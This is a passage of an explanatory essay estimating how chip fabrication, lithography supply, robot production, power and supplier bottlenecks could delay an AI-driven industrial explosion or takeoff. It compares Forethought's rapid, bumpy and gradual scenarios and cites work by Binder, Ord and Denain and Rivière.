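Extra saving helps only up to about 70% of output. Beyond that, the makers of machinery and metals can't expand any faster, however much others invest. Tearing down shops and offices for their materials would gain a few months at most.

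These results make a tenfold rise in output within a few years look even less likely. They also start from the day when machines can do all the work, which may come well after AI can do AI research. A first doubling in four years is modest by the standards of the AI industry, since data centres are on course to almost double their electricity use between 2025 and 2030.

AI could get more power before then by taking it from other users. If AI uses 0.65% of the world's electricity, it could use 15 times as much and still leave nine-tenths for everyone else. Its share of advanced chips could grow much less, because high-performance computing already brings in about two-thirds of TSMC's revenue.

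### Where robots and chip design stand

Few of the machines that Binder's economy needs exist yet. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output was doubling every six months, but most buyers wanted the robots for research or publicity because few of the robots could do useful work. Manufacturers also made about 570,000 robotic arms of the kind car plants have used for decades, but output of these arms takes about eight years to double.

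If robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think factories could certainly be making 1.5 million to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and perhaps 5 million to 10 million. The scarcest parts are precision gears called reducers, and the present supply is enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Reducers only need to be accurate to within micrometres and can be made without clean rooms, so they are much easier to make than chips. Denain and Rivière assume that humans manage the expansion, so production might grow faster under superhuman managers.

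Building sites are harder for robots than factories because the surroundings change every day. Robots there mostly do one job each, such as drilling ceilings or laying bricks, while people do the rest. A finished chip factory is already highly automated, with machines carrying the wafers from step to step. But much of the wait for a new one comes from putting up the building, installing hundreds of machines and getting them to work together, which is still mostly skilled human work.

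AI has made more progress in chip design. In 2021, Google researchers reported in *Nature* that their AI system could arrange the blocks of a chip in under six hours, a job that took engineers months, and Google used it for its own AI chips. Other researchers have disputed how much better it was than existing software. Such tools shorten the design stage. Design improvements are the quickest improvements in chip technology to take effect, because a fab can often start making a new design with its existing equipment. Better lithography machines take much longer, because ASML has to build them and chipmakers have to install them. Faster design does not increase the number of wafers that fabs can produce.

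### What money can hurry

AI can also earn the money to buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues left this financial loop out of their estimate of 0.56 for the core feedback loop. In the fuller version of their model, the financial loop would raise the total to the threshold of 1 if 1% more training compute and data raised revenue by 0.44%. A slightly smaller increase in revenue would be enough, because revenue also pays for experiments.

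The formula assumes that a company's stock of chips can grow in proportion to its income. One company can achieve this by outbidding others, but the whole industry can't when chip factories are running at full capacity. If every AI company doubled its spending on chips in a year when supply grew by 30%, the price of a chip would rise by about 54% and the industry would get only 30% more chips.

War production shows how much faster manufacturing can grow when money is not a constraint. American output of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. For tanks, yearly growth rose from about 2.6-fold to 4.5-fold. Denain and Rivière find that the yearly growth factor became 1.4 to 2.2 times as large in the cases most like a robot boom. But even with enormous government spending, the United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry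 from almost nothing.

ASML plans to make 30% more lithography machines each year. If a wartime effort raised that growth factor by as much as in these cases, output would grow 1.8- to 2.9-fold a year, and a thousandfold increase would take 7 to 12 years instead of 26. Even this may be optimistic. Tank production grew quickly partly because car factories could switch to making tanks, and no other industry has factories that could switch to making lithography machines.

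Spending more money seems to help more with building many factories than with finishing any one of them sooner. A company that starts ten fabs instead of one gets ten times the output after four years, but nothing extra before then. Experience and nearby suppliers do more to shorten construction. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, while similar projects outside China typically take two years or more. TSMC's quickest new fab also benefits from experience and nearby suppliers.

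### Delays that AI might not shorten

Like AI research, chip research can be held back by a shortage of experiments, and each result takes longer. A wafer goes through hundreds of steps in a fixed order, so extra machines let a fab process more wafers but don't finish any one wafer sooner. If a test wafer takes three months and each experiment depends on the one before, a team can run only four experiments a year, however fast its members think. Better simulations would reduce the number of tests, and AI could run many tests in parallel, but somebody would still have to make the final process work in a real factory.

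A fab also depends on many suppliers, and each has suppliers of its own. Suppose 20 of them must all triple their output within two years, and each has an independent 90% chance of doing so. The chance that all 20 succeed is about 12%. Forethought replies that AI will speed up the quickest parts first and that the resulting progress will speed up the slower ones. That is plausible when a slow part contributes little or has a substitute, but advanced chipmaking has no substitute yet for ASML's machines.

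Binder's tables can't settle this point because they group firms into broad industries. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* thought advanced chip production might well be the main bottleneck because it is complex and slow to expand. Binder answered that chips make up a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that such an economy could handle long lead times by building capacity in advance. He agreed that he hadn't studied the question in detail. His answer works for an economy that has been growing steadily for years, but not for one where demand jumps unexpectedly. Another commenter suggested that older kinds of chip would be much easier to mass-produce. Those might be good enough to control robots, but they would be a poor replacement for the chips that train the most advanced AI.

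Politics may hold up power plants less than it holds up chips. Binder doubts that regulation could stop an industrial explosion, because some country would allow one to become much richer and stronger than its neighbours. Forethought thinks a full-stack explosion might favour China and the Gulf states, since they can approve and build industrial projects quickly. But a permissive government can't import lithography machines if the Netherlands won't sell them, so a few governments could delay the expansion of advanced chipmaking even if many others wanted to speed it up.

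Long delays also mean long generation times. Ord lists faster chips as a possible feedback loop, but notes practical limits on how quickly anyone can produce a new generation of them, especially if it needs a new method. If the generation time for chip production is three years and each cycle multiplies output by ten, a thousandfold gain takes nine years, or three if AI cuts the generation time to one year. A slow loop can still transform the world, but not within months unless its generation time first becomes much shorter.

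### Postponed or overtaken

Forethought describes three scenarios. In the rapid one, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI finds much quicker ways to build factories. In the bumpy one, software improves about a thousandfold before slowing, and further progress has to wait for hardware. In the gradual one, neither software nor chip research is enough, so progress starts at about the pace of the early 2020s and speeds up as robots build more factories.

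In the rapid scenario, superintelligence arrives before the new factories, so physical limits affect only the order of events. In the bumpy scenario, they delay the later part of the takeoff. With hardware growing 2.1-fold a year, another thousandfold gain would take nine and a half years, or a little under five if AI doubled that pace. In the gradual scenario, physical limits delay nearly the whole takeoff, probably by a decade or more.

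None of the estimates suggests that physical limits would permanently prevent a takeoff, but they don't show that one is likely either. The forum user who shared Moorhouse's (2026) interview, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, similarly thought that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence of how likely it is. In a July interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord said that self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, though he finds the possibility credible.

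AI seems unlikely to speed up construction much in the next few years. Chipmakers already have strong demand, very high profits and AI design tools, yet they still say new capacity will take years. The robots that might build fabs faster are not ready, and most of the factories that would make those robots have not been built. A takeoff that began before the early 2030s and lasted only a year or two would therefore have to come almost entirely from better software running on chips that already existed or were on order.
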